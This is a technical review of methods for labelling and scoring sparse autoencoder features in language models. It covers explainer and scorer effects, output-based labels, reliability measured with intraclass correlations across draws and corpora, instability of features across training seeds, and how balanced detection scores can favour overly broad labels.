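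| Explainer | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 21.0 and 27.8 | 33.9 and 27.9 | 37.6 and 16.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 and 49.4 | 55.7 and 49.7 | 44.4 and 18.8 |
| GPT-5 | 38.9 and 49.3 | 54.5 and 46.7 | 35.3 and 18.6 |
| SAEExplainer | 46.1 and 54.5 | 58.4 and 52.3 | 53.6 and 26.6 |

On the two smaller networks, the labels by Claude and GPT-5 scored 1.6 to 1.9 times as high as the default labels by GPT-4o mini. On Gemma 2 27B the gain was much smaller, and at one layer GPT-5's labels scored slightly lower than the default ones. All three sets came ready-made from Neuronpedia, so differences in prompts or examples could explain part of these results.

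The explainer probably mattered more here than in Paulo and colleagues' experiment because the tests were different. Overly broad labels do much worse when someone has to write new text from them than when a scorer uses them to recognize activating snippets. For example, GPT-4o mini labelled one Gemma feature "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A scorer could still use this label to pick out many activating snippets from a random collection, since most random text has nothing to do with programming, but a new text about web development didn't activate the feature. SAEExplainer's label mentioned the programming language Dart and some of its libraries, and a text written to fit it activated the feature strongly.

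### Exchanging the explainer and the scorer

When a label gets a low score, either the explainer or the scorer may be at fault. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, had two models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, write labels and grade each other's. They used eight networks. For each autoencoder they took 100 random features and the 100 "most important" ones, whose removal does the most damage to the network's predictions. The score is the AUC for telling activating text from random inactive text. For standard autoencoders, five of the eight networks gave these averages:

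| Network | Random features: Qwen explains | Random features: Mistral explains | Important features: Qwen explains | Important features: Mistral explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.714 | 0.470 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.734 | 0.551 | 0.669 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.764 | 0.521 | 0.586 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.783 | 0.835 | 0.831 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.777 | 0.761 | 0.728 |

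For random features, scores were 0.02 to 0.06 higher in all eight networks when Qwen explained and Mistral graded. For the most important features, scores were up to 0.20 higher in five networks when Mistral explained and Qwen graded, so neither arrangement was better overall.

The experiment doesn't show which model writes better labels, because both roles changed at once. Suppose that a score is the sum of an explainer effect e and a scorer effect s. The difference between the two arrangements is then

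(e_Qwen + s_Mistral) − (e_Mistral + s_Qwen) = (e_Qwen − e_Mistral) − (s_Qwen − s_Mistral)

If Qwen were better than Mistral by the same amount in both roles, the difference would be zero. Separating the effects requires two more arrangements, in which each model scores its own labels. The explainer effect would then be the average advantage of Qwen's labels over Mistral's with the scorer held fixed. The additive model may be too simple, since a model might be unusually good at using its own labels.

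The choice of arrangement also affected the study's main comparison. In many networks, a single direction accounts for most of the variation in activations. Delisle and Tan found that standard autoencoders use an arbitrary group of features to rebuild this direction, and that these features often rank among the most important. They therefore removed the direction before training the autoencoder and added it back afterwards. On GPT-2, this raised the average score of the most important features by 0.257 when Qwen wrote the explanations (95% interval 0.196 to 0.313), but by only 0.049 when Mistral wrote them (0.008 to 0.092). In each of the eight networks, scores either rose under both arrangements or fell under both, but often by different amounts.

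In a harder version of the test, where the inactive texts were ones on which a similar feature was active, even the direction of the effect was less certain. With Qwen as the explainer, the score for GPT-2 rose from 0.411 to 0.633, but with Mistral it fell slightly, from 0.629 to 0.619. The pattern was the same for the Qwen-2.5-7B network. A researcher with only one pair of models could therefore have concluded either that the change helped a lot or that it did nothing.

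### Labels based on what a unit does

All these explainers except SAEExplainer read text that activates the unit. A unit also affects what the network outputs next, and this effect can be easier to describe. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description. Its label scored only 0.6 on detection.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two ways to base labels on such effects. The simpler one needs no input text at all. A feature has a vector v, which is the direction it adds to the network's internal state. The network's last step turns that state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, using a matrix W_U. Applying this step to the feature's own vector gives

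w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

where LayerNorm is the network's usual rescaling. The highest entries in w belong to the tokens that the feature promotes, and the lowest to those it suppresses. GPT-4o mini read the top and bottom 50 tokens and wrote a label from them.

The second method measures the effect directly by running the network on 32 random snippets, setting the feature to a high value and recording which token scores change most on average. GPT-4o mini again writes a label from the list of these tokens. This takes more computation but includes everything the later layers do with the feature.

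Gur-Arieh and colleagues evaluated the labels with an input test and an output test. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the network continued prompts such as "I think" with the feature turned up, then repeated this for each of two other features. A judge model chose which of the three sets of texts fitted the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

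Labels based on activating text usually did better on the input test, while labels based on effects on the model's output usually did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. For neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, labels based on activating text passed the input test 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% and 74.0% for the two output methods. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence did best overall, and on Gemma 2 features they beat the best single method on both tests by 6 to 10 percentage points.

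The results also depended on how the researchers combined the evidence. Giving the explainer all the raw material at once generally did better on the input test, while writing separate labels and joining them did better on the output test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that the input test favours longer, more detailed descriptions because a writer with more details to draw on is more likely to include at least one word that activates the feature. If so, part of the improvement on that test comes from length.

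For 100 Gemma 2 features, they compared by hand the labels from activating text with those from the vocabulary method:

| Relation between the two labels | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that together give a fuller description | 23% |
| The output label is more general | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

In the second group, one feature had the labels "References to political events and milestones" and "Concepts related to time measurement such as days, weeks, weekends, and months". Another example is a feature that activates on text about business and competition but promotes words about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

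With only 100 features, the true share of similar pairs could plausibly be between about 31% and 51%. The share is probably lower among features in general, because the comparison included only labels that passed both tests. A feature whose inputs and outputs had little in common would often be excluded, because its output label would fail the input test.

The two labels can differ without either being wrong, because they serve different purposes. "War" may be a good description of what the business feature promotes but a poor one of what activates it. A published label should therefore include the evidence behind it.

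The output methods can also label features that have no known activating text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues searched for inputs that would activate 1,850 features that had never activated in Neuronpedia's data. They succeeded with 576, including 62% of the features from the network's residual stream, the running state to which each layer adds. But only 70 of the 576 activated on a sentence that a language model had written from the labels. Most responded to a start-of-text marker followed by one token that the feature promotes or suppresses. The token lists helped to find activating inputs, but this is weak evidence that the labels describe those inputs well.

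### Other wording and repeated runs

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that similar instructions gave nearly the same results. Their explainer is a language model trained to describe a feature from its vector, which they add to the model's internal state while it reads a fixed instruction. It receives no example text. They trained a separate explainer for each wording and tested it with that same wording. The result suggests that an explainer can be trained with any of several instructions, but they didn't test rewording the prompt of a finished explainer, which is the usual situation with GPT-5 or Claude.

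Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that their output methods and combined prompts were sensitive to the choice of prompt. They also generated their own descriptions of 1,080 features from activating text, and these matched Neuronpedia's. Such labels can evidently be reproduced to some extent when the evidence and method are similar.

Delisle and Tan removed random variation by using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word. This makes a run repeatable, but the label can still depend on an arbitrary detail of the prompt. Meng and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much a new random seed would change the results.

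In the training method of He and colleagues, the explainer writes several labels for one feature from the same prompt. The method can learn from these labels only if some activate the feature much more than others, so label quality must vary between repeated runs for at least some features.

To isolate the effect of wording, a study would need to vary the instruction while keeping the explainer, examples and format fixed, and run each instruction several times. If five runs of one prompt already give three different labels, a fourth label after a small rewording does not show that the wording mattered.

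### When two labels make the same claim

Counting changed labels requires a rule for when two labels are the same. Meng and colleagues used a language model to judge whether their explainer's label agreed with Neuronpedia's. For their best explainer, the model judged that the labels agreed for 52.3% of 1,000 features with reasonably reliable Neuronpedia labels, and for 56.1% of another 1,000 chosen by a stricter standard. These rates seem low for an explainer trained to imitate Neuronpedia's labels, but it is impossible to tell from a mismatch alone which label is wrong.

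Some of their examples illustrate why the texts alone are a poor guide:

| Neuronpedia | SAEVerbalizer |
|---|---|
| Gu followed by letters or syllables | gu- prefix |
| lasting, enduring, eternal states | forever |
| energetic social activities and atmospheres | lively atmosphere |

The first two labels share few words but describe almost the same inputs, since both cover "Gucci" and "guarana". The labels in the second row are close in meaning, but only the Neuronpedia label fits "an enduring friendship". Meng and colleagues report that this feature's strongest activation is consistently on the word "forever", which favours the narrower label.

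A better method is to compare the sets of inputs each label applies to, using intersection over union, which is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. Counting the inputs on which the labels agree is misleading for rare concepts. If each label applies to a different 1% of a corpus, the two agree on 98% of inputs because neither applies to them, but their intersection over union is 0.

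Only inputs that fit one label but not the other can help us choose between them. For the Llama feature, these would include ordinary sentences with verbs like "signs", which fit only GPT-5's label. Sentences such as "she hates Paris" would show whether the word needs to be in a film title.

Similar wording can also hide differences between features. He and colleagues give the example of two features with the Neuronpedia labels "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development". SAEExplainer described the first in terms of HTML and CSS elements, and the second in terms of code for filling and restructuring databases. For pairs of features with very different vectors, He and colleagues found that the average similarity between labels was 0.475 for Neuronpedia's default labels, 0.406 for Claude's and 0.383 for SAEExplainer's.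 A weaker explainer may therefore appear more stable because it tends to write the same vague phrases.

### Revising a label after testing it

An explainer can also use test results to improve its label. The simplest way is to write several labels and keep the best. Transluce, a research organisation, did this for neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, choosing labels by their simulation scores. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test, 89.8% of the chosen labels passed, compared with 85.6% of labels written once from the same kind of evidence.

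SAEExplainer goes further by training the explainer on such results. He and colleagues first taught a language model to imitate Neuronpedia's labels, given only a feature's vector. For each new feature, the model wrote several candidate labels e. Another model wrote texts T(e) to fit each candidate, and the candidate's score was the highest activation a(t) of the feature on any of them:

s(e) = max over t in T(e) of a(t)

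The highest-scoring label became the preferred answer. The rejected answer was usually the best of those that scored clearly lower, so the explainer had to learn from plausible mistakes. He and colleagues trained the explainer on these pairs, then used the improved explainer to produce new pairs and trained it once more.

The first round changed one feature's label from "references to naval ships and their specifications" to a description of shipbuilding and naval history. The second made it about the building and commissioning of ships, particularly those of the Royal Navy, "including cancellation and fate information". The share of new texts that activated the feature rose from 0 to 0.8 and then to 1. In a comparison at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the first round raised the pass rate on Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test by 20.3 percentage points and on their output test by 5. The second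 round brought smaller gains.

SAEExplainer's lead in generative accuracy is partly expected, because its training rewards almost the same thing. Its lead is less consistent on the input and output tests. At one layer of Gemma 2 9B, 84.3% of its labels passed the input test, compared with 86.3% for both Claude and GPT-5. At one layer of Gemma 2 27B, GPT-5 did slightly better on the output test, with 40.0% against 38.3%. The published percentages are consistent with 300 features per layer, in which case neither gap is more than six features.

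A miss suggests that the label is too broad, while a false positive suggests that it is too narrow or leaves out a second meaning. SAEExplainer's reward uses only texts written to fit the label, so it can't detect false positives. The Royal Navy label would get the same perfect score if the feature also activated on merchant ships, or on something unrelated to ships.

*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) addresses how to revise labels, and Meng and colleagues cite it for the problem of overly broad labels. Any revision procedure needs both texts written from the label and activating texts that the explainer has not yet seen, including weakly activating ones. With only texts written from the label, the safest revision is nearly always to narrow the label.

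## How far the scores repeat

Choosing the best of several labels by score makes sense only if each label would get roughly the same score in a second test. Otherwise, the ranking could change from one test to the next. How closely a score repeats is called its reliability, though a reliable score can still be wrong every time.

### The intraclass correlation

Suppose the labels of three features score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in one test and 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in a second. No score changes by more than 0.1, which is small compared with the differences between the features. If the second test had given 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 instead, the first would have been a poor guide to it. The average is 0.6 for each set of scores, so averages can't distinguish the two cases.

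The intraclass correlation (ICC) can. It is the share of the total variance that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_within is the variance of repeated scores for the same feature. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019) note in *Intraclass correlation* that the ICC is sensitive to whether the things measured keep their rank order.

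To estimate the ICC from k scores per feature, let W be the variance of a feature's own scores, averaged over the features, and let B be k times the variance of the features' averages. The estimate is

(B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W)

In the first case, B is 0.125 and W is 0.0033, so the ICC is 0.95. In the second, B is 0.005 and W is 0.083, and the ICC is −0.89.

A true ICC can't be negative, because variances can't be. But the estimate subtracts W from B, and if the scores are pure noise, B and W are equal on average, so W can come out larger and make the estimate negative. A slightly negative estimate therefore usually means the true value is close to 0, as *Reliability of DNA methylation measures using Illumina methylation BeadChip* explains. By a common convention, values below 0.5, where more than half of the variance is noise, are poor, values from 0.5 to 0.75 are moderate, those up to 0.9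 are good and higher ones are excellent.

The ICC also depends on which features are in the sample. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* points out that either measuring more precisely or choosing more varied subjects can raise it. If all the labels in a sample are about equally good, even a precise score will have a low ICC.

### Five things to vary

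Van der Ben and colleagues measured the reliability of simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores. They used sparse autoencoders for two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B, with about 250 features in most experiments. Gemini Flash, a Google model, did all the scoring and wrote the labels unless the experiment called for another explainer. The experiments varied five things:

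- **Corpus.** The passages came from the Pile (a mixed collection on which both autoencoders were trained), C4 (web text), Wikipedia or GitHub code. Each corpus supplied 10,000 passages of 32 tokens.
- **Draw.** Five random selections of examples came from the same corpus.
- **Explainer.** Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini wrote labels from the same ten passages.
- **Paraphrase.** Gemini Flash reworded each finished label three times. The explainer's prompt did not change, and the scorer graded every version on the same texts.
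- **Architecture.** Three types of autoencoder took part: BatchTopK, which fixes how many features are active on average, Matryoshka, which trains its features in nested groups, and a standard one.

A new draw changes more than a paraphrase does. According to the appendix, each draw picks ten passages at random from the 100 that activate the feature most, and the explainer writes a new label from them. The appendix attributes the variation in scores to the test texts, so these apparently change too. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a new label from the effect of new test texts.

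These are the ICCs, with Pythia first and Apertus second:

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

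Simulation and detection scores change little when a label is reworded. Detection scores also stay similar when a different explainer writes the label. But no score is reliable across draws or corpora.

The comparisons between corpora are the hardest to interpret, because a feature may really behave differently in program code and in encyclopedia articles. On three of the corpora, one Pythia feature had simulation scores between 0.74 and 0.81, with labels about product descriptions, promotional text and code comments. On Wikipedia, its label was about disclosures and directives and scored 0.44. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that the scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. This suggests that at least some of the variation is noise.

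### Why simulation does so badly across draws

The negative ICCs for simulation may come from shifts in the average score between draws. Van der Ben and colleagues instead take them to mean that simulation's rankings are less consistent than chance. In their table, the average simulation scores of the five draws on Pythia were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. With 239 features, averages from independent draws should differ by only a few hundredths. On Apertus, the averages were 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13, so the draws ranked in the same order as on Pythia. Average purity also shifted between draws, again in the same order on both networks, while the detection averages hardly moved.

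The paper doesn't explain the shift, but something common to all the features in a draw must have caused it. For example, a shared random seed could have picked the same ranks from every feature's top 100, or the program might have matched some texts with the wrong activations. An average below zero is especially strange, since it means the scorer tended to predict high activations where the real ones were low.

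The version of the ICC used for draws counts such a shift as noise within each feature, and a large shift can push the estimate below zero. *Comparing repeatability metrics for quantitative susceptibility mapping in the head and neck* uses the same version because no systematic difference between repetitions was expected. Removing the shift approximately, using the published averages and standard deviations, raises the ICC for simulation to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. These values are still poor, so the order of the features does change from draw to draw, but the shift had made the problem look worse.

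### Why detection and fuzzing have low ICCs

A normal detection test has only 20 passages, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05. On Pythia, the standard deviation of detection scores within a draw was only 0.05 to 0.06, so a single answer could move a feature past many others in the ranking. In a longer test, each answer would change the score less, and the ICC would probably be higher.

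Fuzzing scores averaged between 0.51 and 0.57 in every experiment, where 0.5 is chance. Real labels did much better than chance in Paulo and colleagues' experiments. If nearly all labels score close to chance, there is little difference between features' scores for a repeat test to reproduce.

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude from the low ICC across paraphrases that fuzzing responds to wording rather than meaning. The low ICC could equally mean that their version of the test barely worked for any wording. Some of the estimates are also very imprecise. For fuzzing across explainers on Pythia, the 95% interval runs from −0.13 to 0.65.

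### Pipeline choices against autoencoder types

Researchers often use these scores to decide which type of autoencoder is easier to interpret. To find out whether the scores are good enough for this, van der Ben and colleagues estimated how much of the variation each of the five factors causes. Their results are below, in per cent, again with Pythia first:

| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | Architecture |
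|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

These figures come from the appendix. The main text gives some different ones, such as 59% instead of 50% for simulation across draws on Pythia. The paper calls the figures shares of the total variance, but each row adds up to about 100% with no share for differences between features, so they are better read as shares of the variation caused by these five factors.

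The four pipeline choices together outweigh architecture for every score, but the comparison is uneven. A feature has no counterpart in another autoencoder, so architecture can only contribute a difference between averages. The other shares must include changes in individual features. For simulation on Pythia, the averages range from 0.57 to 0.71 across the four corpora and from −0.12 to 0.52 across draws, yet the corpus share is 38% and the draw share is 50%. Differences between averages alone could hardly make the corpus share that large.

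Errors in individual features mostly cancel out in an average over 250 of them. On Apertus, the detection averages of the five draws lay between 0.599 and 0.604, while those of the three architectures ranged from 0.618 to 0.700. The variation between random draws is therefore not a good reason to dismiss the differences between architectures.

The BatchTopK autoencoder averaged 0.700 in the comparison of architectures but 0.617 in the explainer experiment, although both used the Pile and Gemini Flash. That gap is as large as the one between architectures. It may come from different rules for including features, since some experiments included features with fewer than ten activating passages. Requiring ten would have removed about half of the Apertus features.

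The choice of score can also change which architecture looks best. On Pythia, the standard autoencoder beat Matryoshka by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation, the two tied on fuzzing, and Matryoshka had the higher average on detection.

### The top ten

Many uses of labels depend on individual features, for example when a researcher picks the ten highest-scoring ones to study or to steer the model with. A stable average does not show that the scores of individual features repeat. On Pythia, the average detection score was between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora, but the ICC across corpora was only 0.15.

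Van der Ben and colleagues compare two top-k lists by their intersection over union. For two random lists from N features, this is about k/(2N − k). The lift is the observed value divided by this chance value, so a lift of 1 means the lists agree no more than random ones would. With 250 features, two random lists of ten share 0.4 features on average.

The lift for simulation across draws was 0.8 on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus, so the top ten from one draw did not help predict the top ten from the next. The detection lists shared about nine out of ten features across paraphrases on both networks.

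The two explainers agreed much less. The published lifts, converted back into counts, imply that their top tens on Pythia shared four features for simulation, one for detection, three for fuzzing and six for purity. The single shared feature for detection is surprising given an ICC of 0.75, but ties may explain it. Detection scores move in steps of 0.05, so many features probably tie at the edge of the top ten, and the choice of which to include is arbitrary.

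### Similar labels with different scores

A feature's score can change between draws even when its label stays the same, so checking that the labels repeat does not show that the scores do. Feature 2208 of the Pythia autoencoder received the label "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions" in three of the five draws, with simulation scores of 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. The other two labels were nearly the same, and one of them scored −0.18. Since the wording hardly changed, the test texts are the likely cause of the differences in score.

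Van der Ben and colleagues compared labels by turning each into a vector and taking the cosine similarity. On Pythia, the average similarity was 0.94 across paraphrases, 0.89 across draws, 0.85 across explainers and 0.84 across corpora. Label similarity was not a good guide to the reliability of simulation and purity scores, which were much less reliable across draws than across explainers even though the labels were more similar across draws.

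The lowest of these values doesn't show that the labels agree. One Apertus feature had labels about titles and headings, the ends of phrases, passive constructions and assembly code, depending on the corpus, yet the average cosine similarity between them was 0.81. On this scale, 0.84 may be little higher than the similarity between unrelated labels.

Scores can also stay similar when the label changes. Another Apertus feature was labelled as headings on the Pile and as assembly code on GitHub, but its simulation scores on the four corpora were all between 0.68 and 0.82.

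### The cost of averaging

Averaging over several draws makes a score more reliable, because it divides the noise variance by the number of draws n. If a single draw has an ICC of r, the average has an ICC of

R = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. Solving it for n gives

n = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

For detection on Pythia, r is 0.178. Reaching a reliability of 0.75, the usual threshold for "good", takes 0.75 · 0.822 / (0.178 · 0.25) ≈ 13.9, or 14 draws. The 95% interval for r runs from 0.126 to 0.232, so the number needed could be anywhere from 10 to 21. On Apertus, where r is 0.071, reaching 0.75 takes 40 draws. For simulation, the reported ICCs are below zero, so the formula can't be used to estimate the number of draws.

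Fourteen draws require 14 labels and 14 detection tests, or 28 calls to a language model per feature. For an autoencoder with a million features, that is 28 million calls. If the test texts cause most of the noise, keeping one label and testing it on more texts would take less compute.

The formula assumes that errors in different draws are independent. It also applies only to draws from the same 100 passages per feature. The average of 14 draws may be a precise estimate of how well a feature's labels do on those passages, but another corpus could give a different result.

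### A check before comparing scores

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend a stability check before using scores to compare autoencoders. The researcher runs the evaluation several times with one factor changed and computes the ICC and the lift. The draw is the preferred factor because changing it takes the fewest resources. An ICC below 0.5 means the scores are unreliable, and a lift below 2 means the top-ranked features are unlikely to be the same in another run.

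The second threshold, a lift of 2, is too lenient. With 250 features and lists of ten, it means that two lists share fewer than one feature on average. Fuzzing passes it across draws on both networks, with lifts of 6.2 and 4.5, but no score reaches an ICC of 0.5 there. An overlap of several features would be a better requirement for anyone who plans to rely on a top ten.

They also list what every paper should report:

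- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus
- the number of activating examples and how they were chosen
- the number of draws
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability

The scorer should be on this list, along with the number of test texts and the rule for including features. Delisle and Tan's results changed considerably when two models swapped the roles of explainer and scorer.

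The study used only one scorer and one layer of each network, so the ICCs could differ for other scorers or layers. Both explainers were small commercial models, and a comparison with a much stronger one might show larger differences. The same model reworded the labels and scored them, which could have made the paraphrases too easy. But when GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases for Pythia instead, the ICCs were similar for simulation (0.80) and detection (0.87). Only the ICC for purity fell clearly, from 0.65 to 0.46.

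### When the features themselves change

In the experiments on corpora, draws, explainers and paraphrases, the autoencoder stayed the same, so only the labels and scores could change. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random starting point, or seed, can change the features as well.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. Two features counted as a match if the cosine similarity of their vectors was at least 0.7. For each feature in one autoencoder, the researchers computed the share of the other 95 autoencoders that contained a match.

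The average share was about 75%. A feature counted as stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. 52.2% of features were stable, 9.8% were unstable, and the other 38% fell in between. Another table in the paper gives 44.7% and 8.0% for what appears to be the same set-up, so the exact shares are uncertain.

The share of unstable features also varies widely between networks and types of autoencoder. It was 0.5% in one layer of Gemma 2 2B and 46.8% in an autoencoder with 65,536 features for Pythia-160M. An older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features on GPT-2 but reproduced the network's activations less accurately. Longer training lowered the share at first, but about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

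Unstable features were active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Their labels tended to describe spelling, such as 'the substring "Tor" at the start of words', while stable features more often had labels about phrases or grammatical roles. Removing unstable features also damaged the network's predictions much less, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many.

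The vectors of unstable features mostly lie in a limited set of directions that is similar from one autoencoder to the next, so these features are not simply noise. Each training run produces different vectors within that set, just as two axes can be drawn at any angle on the same sheet of paper.

To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Features outside the plane reappeared in almost every autoencoder, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding alone can therefore make features unstable, though unstable features in real networks may also have other causes.

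Stable features also had better labels by the usual measure, with 4.5 times as many perfect detection scores as unstable ones. But a high score doesn't show that a feature is stable. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few of the autoencoders' features reappeared in other runs, yet some still had high detection scores.

An unstable score and an unstable feature need different remedies. Feature 2208's simulation score ranges from −0.18 to 0.73, but the feature itself may be stable, and testing its label on more texts would give a better estimate of the score. The "Tor" label may be accurate and get the same score every time, and someone working with that autoencoder can use it. But almost no other autoencoder has a matching feature, so the label is weak evidence that the network itself treats such words as a separate category.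 Researchers can settle this by training a few more autoencoders, but not by testing the label further.

Retraining would also improve comparisons between architectures. Van der Ben and colleagues used one trained autoencoder of each type, so some of the difference between types may be due to the seed. Training several autoencoders of each type would allow an estimate of the seed's effect, by comparing the differences within a type with those between types.

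## Scores that reward wrong labels

A score can give the same result every time it is computed and still rank a wrong label above the right one. A score is valid to the extent that it measures what it should, which here is whether the label is correct.

Suppose that a feature activates on every snippet about chess and on nothing else. A scorer tests two labels for it, "chess" and "games and sport", on 100,000 snippets of ordinary text, 100 of which activate the feature. With the right label, the scorer misses some activating snippets, because a phrase like "agreed to a draw in the third round" clearly concerns a game or sport but may not concern chess. With the wrong label, it misses almost none:

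| | "chess" | "games and sport" |
|---|---|---|
| Activating snippets that the scorer marks | 90 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Other snippets that the scorer marks | 10 of 99,900 | 4,995 of 99,900 |
| Accuracy with equal numbers of both kinds | 95% | 97% |
| F1 on all 100,000 snippets | 0.90 | 0.04 |

With equal numbers of activating and other snippets, as in most detection tests, the wrong label, "games and sport", scores higher. A bigger test would not help, because with thousands of snippets of each kind, the two accuracies would hardly change from run to run and the wrong label would score higher every time.

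At natural frequency, by contrast, the scorer marks 100 snippets as chess, and 90 of them activate the feature. It marks 5,094 as games and sport, but only 99 of those, about 2%, activate it.

### Why equal numbers favour broad labels

On a balanced sample, accuracy is the average of the share of activating inputs that the scorer marks and the share of other inputs that it leaves unmarked. If a label fits every activating input and a share q of the others, its accuracy is 1 − q/2, however rare the activations are. But its label recall falls as activations become rarer, just as label precision falls as the concept becomes rarer. With q = 5%, accuracy is 97.5%, while label recall is 17% if one input in 100 activates the unit and 2%, as in the chess example, if one in 1,000 does.

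Even a perfect score on a balanced sample is weak evidence that a label isn't too broad. If the scorer correctly leaves all 50 non-activating snippets unmarked, the label could still fit about 6% of all non-activating snippets. For a feature that activates on one snippet in 1,000, label recall (the share of snippets fitting the label that activate the feature) could then be as low as 2%.

Small balanced tests remain common. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which presents a language model designed to have interpretable neurons, used ten activating and ten non-activating examples per neuron. The new model's neurons scored 0.866 on average, compared with 0.667 for a dense network of the same width. The test was the same for both networks, so the comparison may well be sound, but ten non-activating examples are too few to show whether a particular label is too broad. Even if the scorer judges that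 none of the ten fit the label, the label could still fit a quarter of all non-activating text.

Simulation scores have a similar problem when half the test texts are the ones that activate the unit most. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) repeated its simulation test with random text only. The scores were much lower, though autoencoder features still did better than the baselines.

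### Two checks for a score

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts the scores from 19 earlier studies into one framework. Each score compares the unit's activations over the probing dataset with the presence of the labelled concept, as judged by annotators or a model. For example, when crowdworkers see only the most activating images and say whether the label fits, they are measuring only label precision.

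The framework makes it possible to test a score by damaging the second list. Oikarinen and colleagues start with the best label for a neuron and make two changes, one at a time:

- They delete half of the concept's annotations at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow.
- They add false annotations at random until the concept is twice as common, which imitates a label that is too broad.

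Either change should lower the score. They counted how often it fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, using neurons from image and language models as well as simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. To pass, a score had to fall in over 90% of cases in every version of the test.

The table gives the results for real neurons. The last column comes from a separate test on neurons whose correct label is known, such as output neurons. It measures how consistently a score ranks correct neuron-label pairs above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect.

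| Score | Fell after deletions | Fell after additions | Known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label precision | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Label recall | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | 0.80 |
| AUC for telling active from inactive inputs | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
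| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| F1 and IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |

Only four of the 18 scores pass, those in the last four rows. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend these and advise against relying on any of the others alone. They also warn that adding a constant to all of a neuron's activations changes the cosine similarity, which makes correlation the safest choice.

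Most failures come from rare concepts. If a label is perfect for a unit that is active on a share f of inputs, doubling the annotations lowers balanced accuracy by f / (2(1 − f)), which is only 0.0005 when one input in 1,000 activates the unit. The same change lowers F1 from 1 to 2/3 and IoU from 1 to 1/2, no matter how rare the concept is. When more than 10% of inputs activated the simulated neurons, every score except label precision passed the test with added annotations.

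The cut-off of 0.001 is arbitrary. With perfect annotations, even a drop of 0.0005 would put the right label first, but in practice rater mistakes and sampling error are far larger than that.

Detection accuracy on a balanced sample estimates balanced accuracy, so it too can score overly broad labels too highly. Detection AUC has the same weakness, and testing with active inputs at their natural frequency would not remove it, because AUC does not depend on the proportions of active and inactive inputs.

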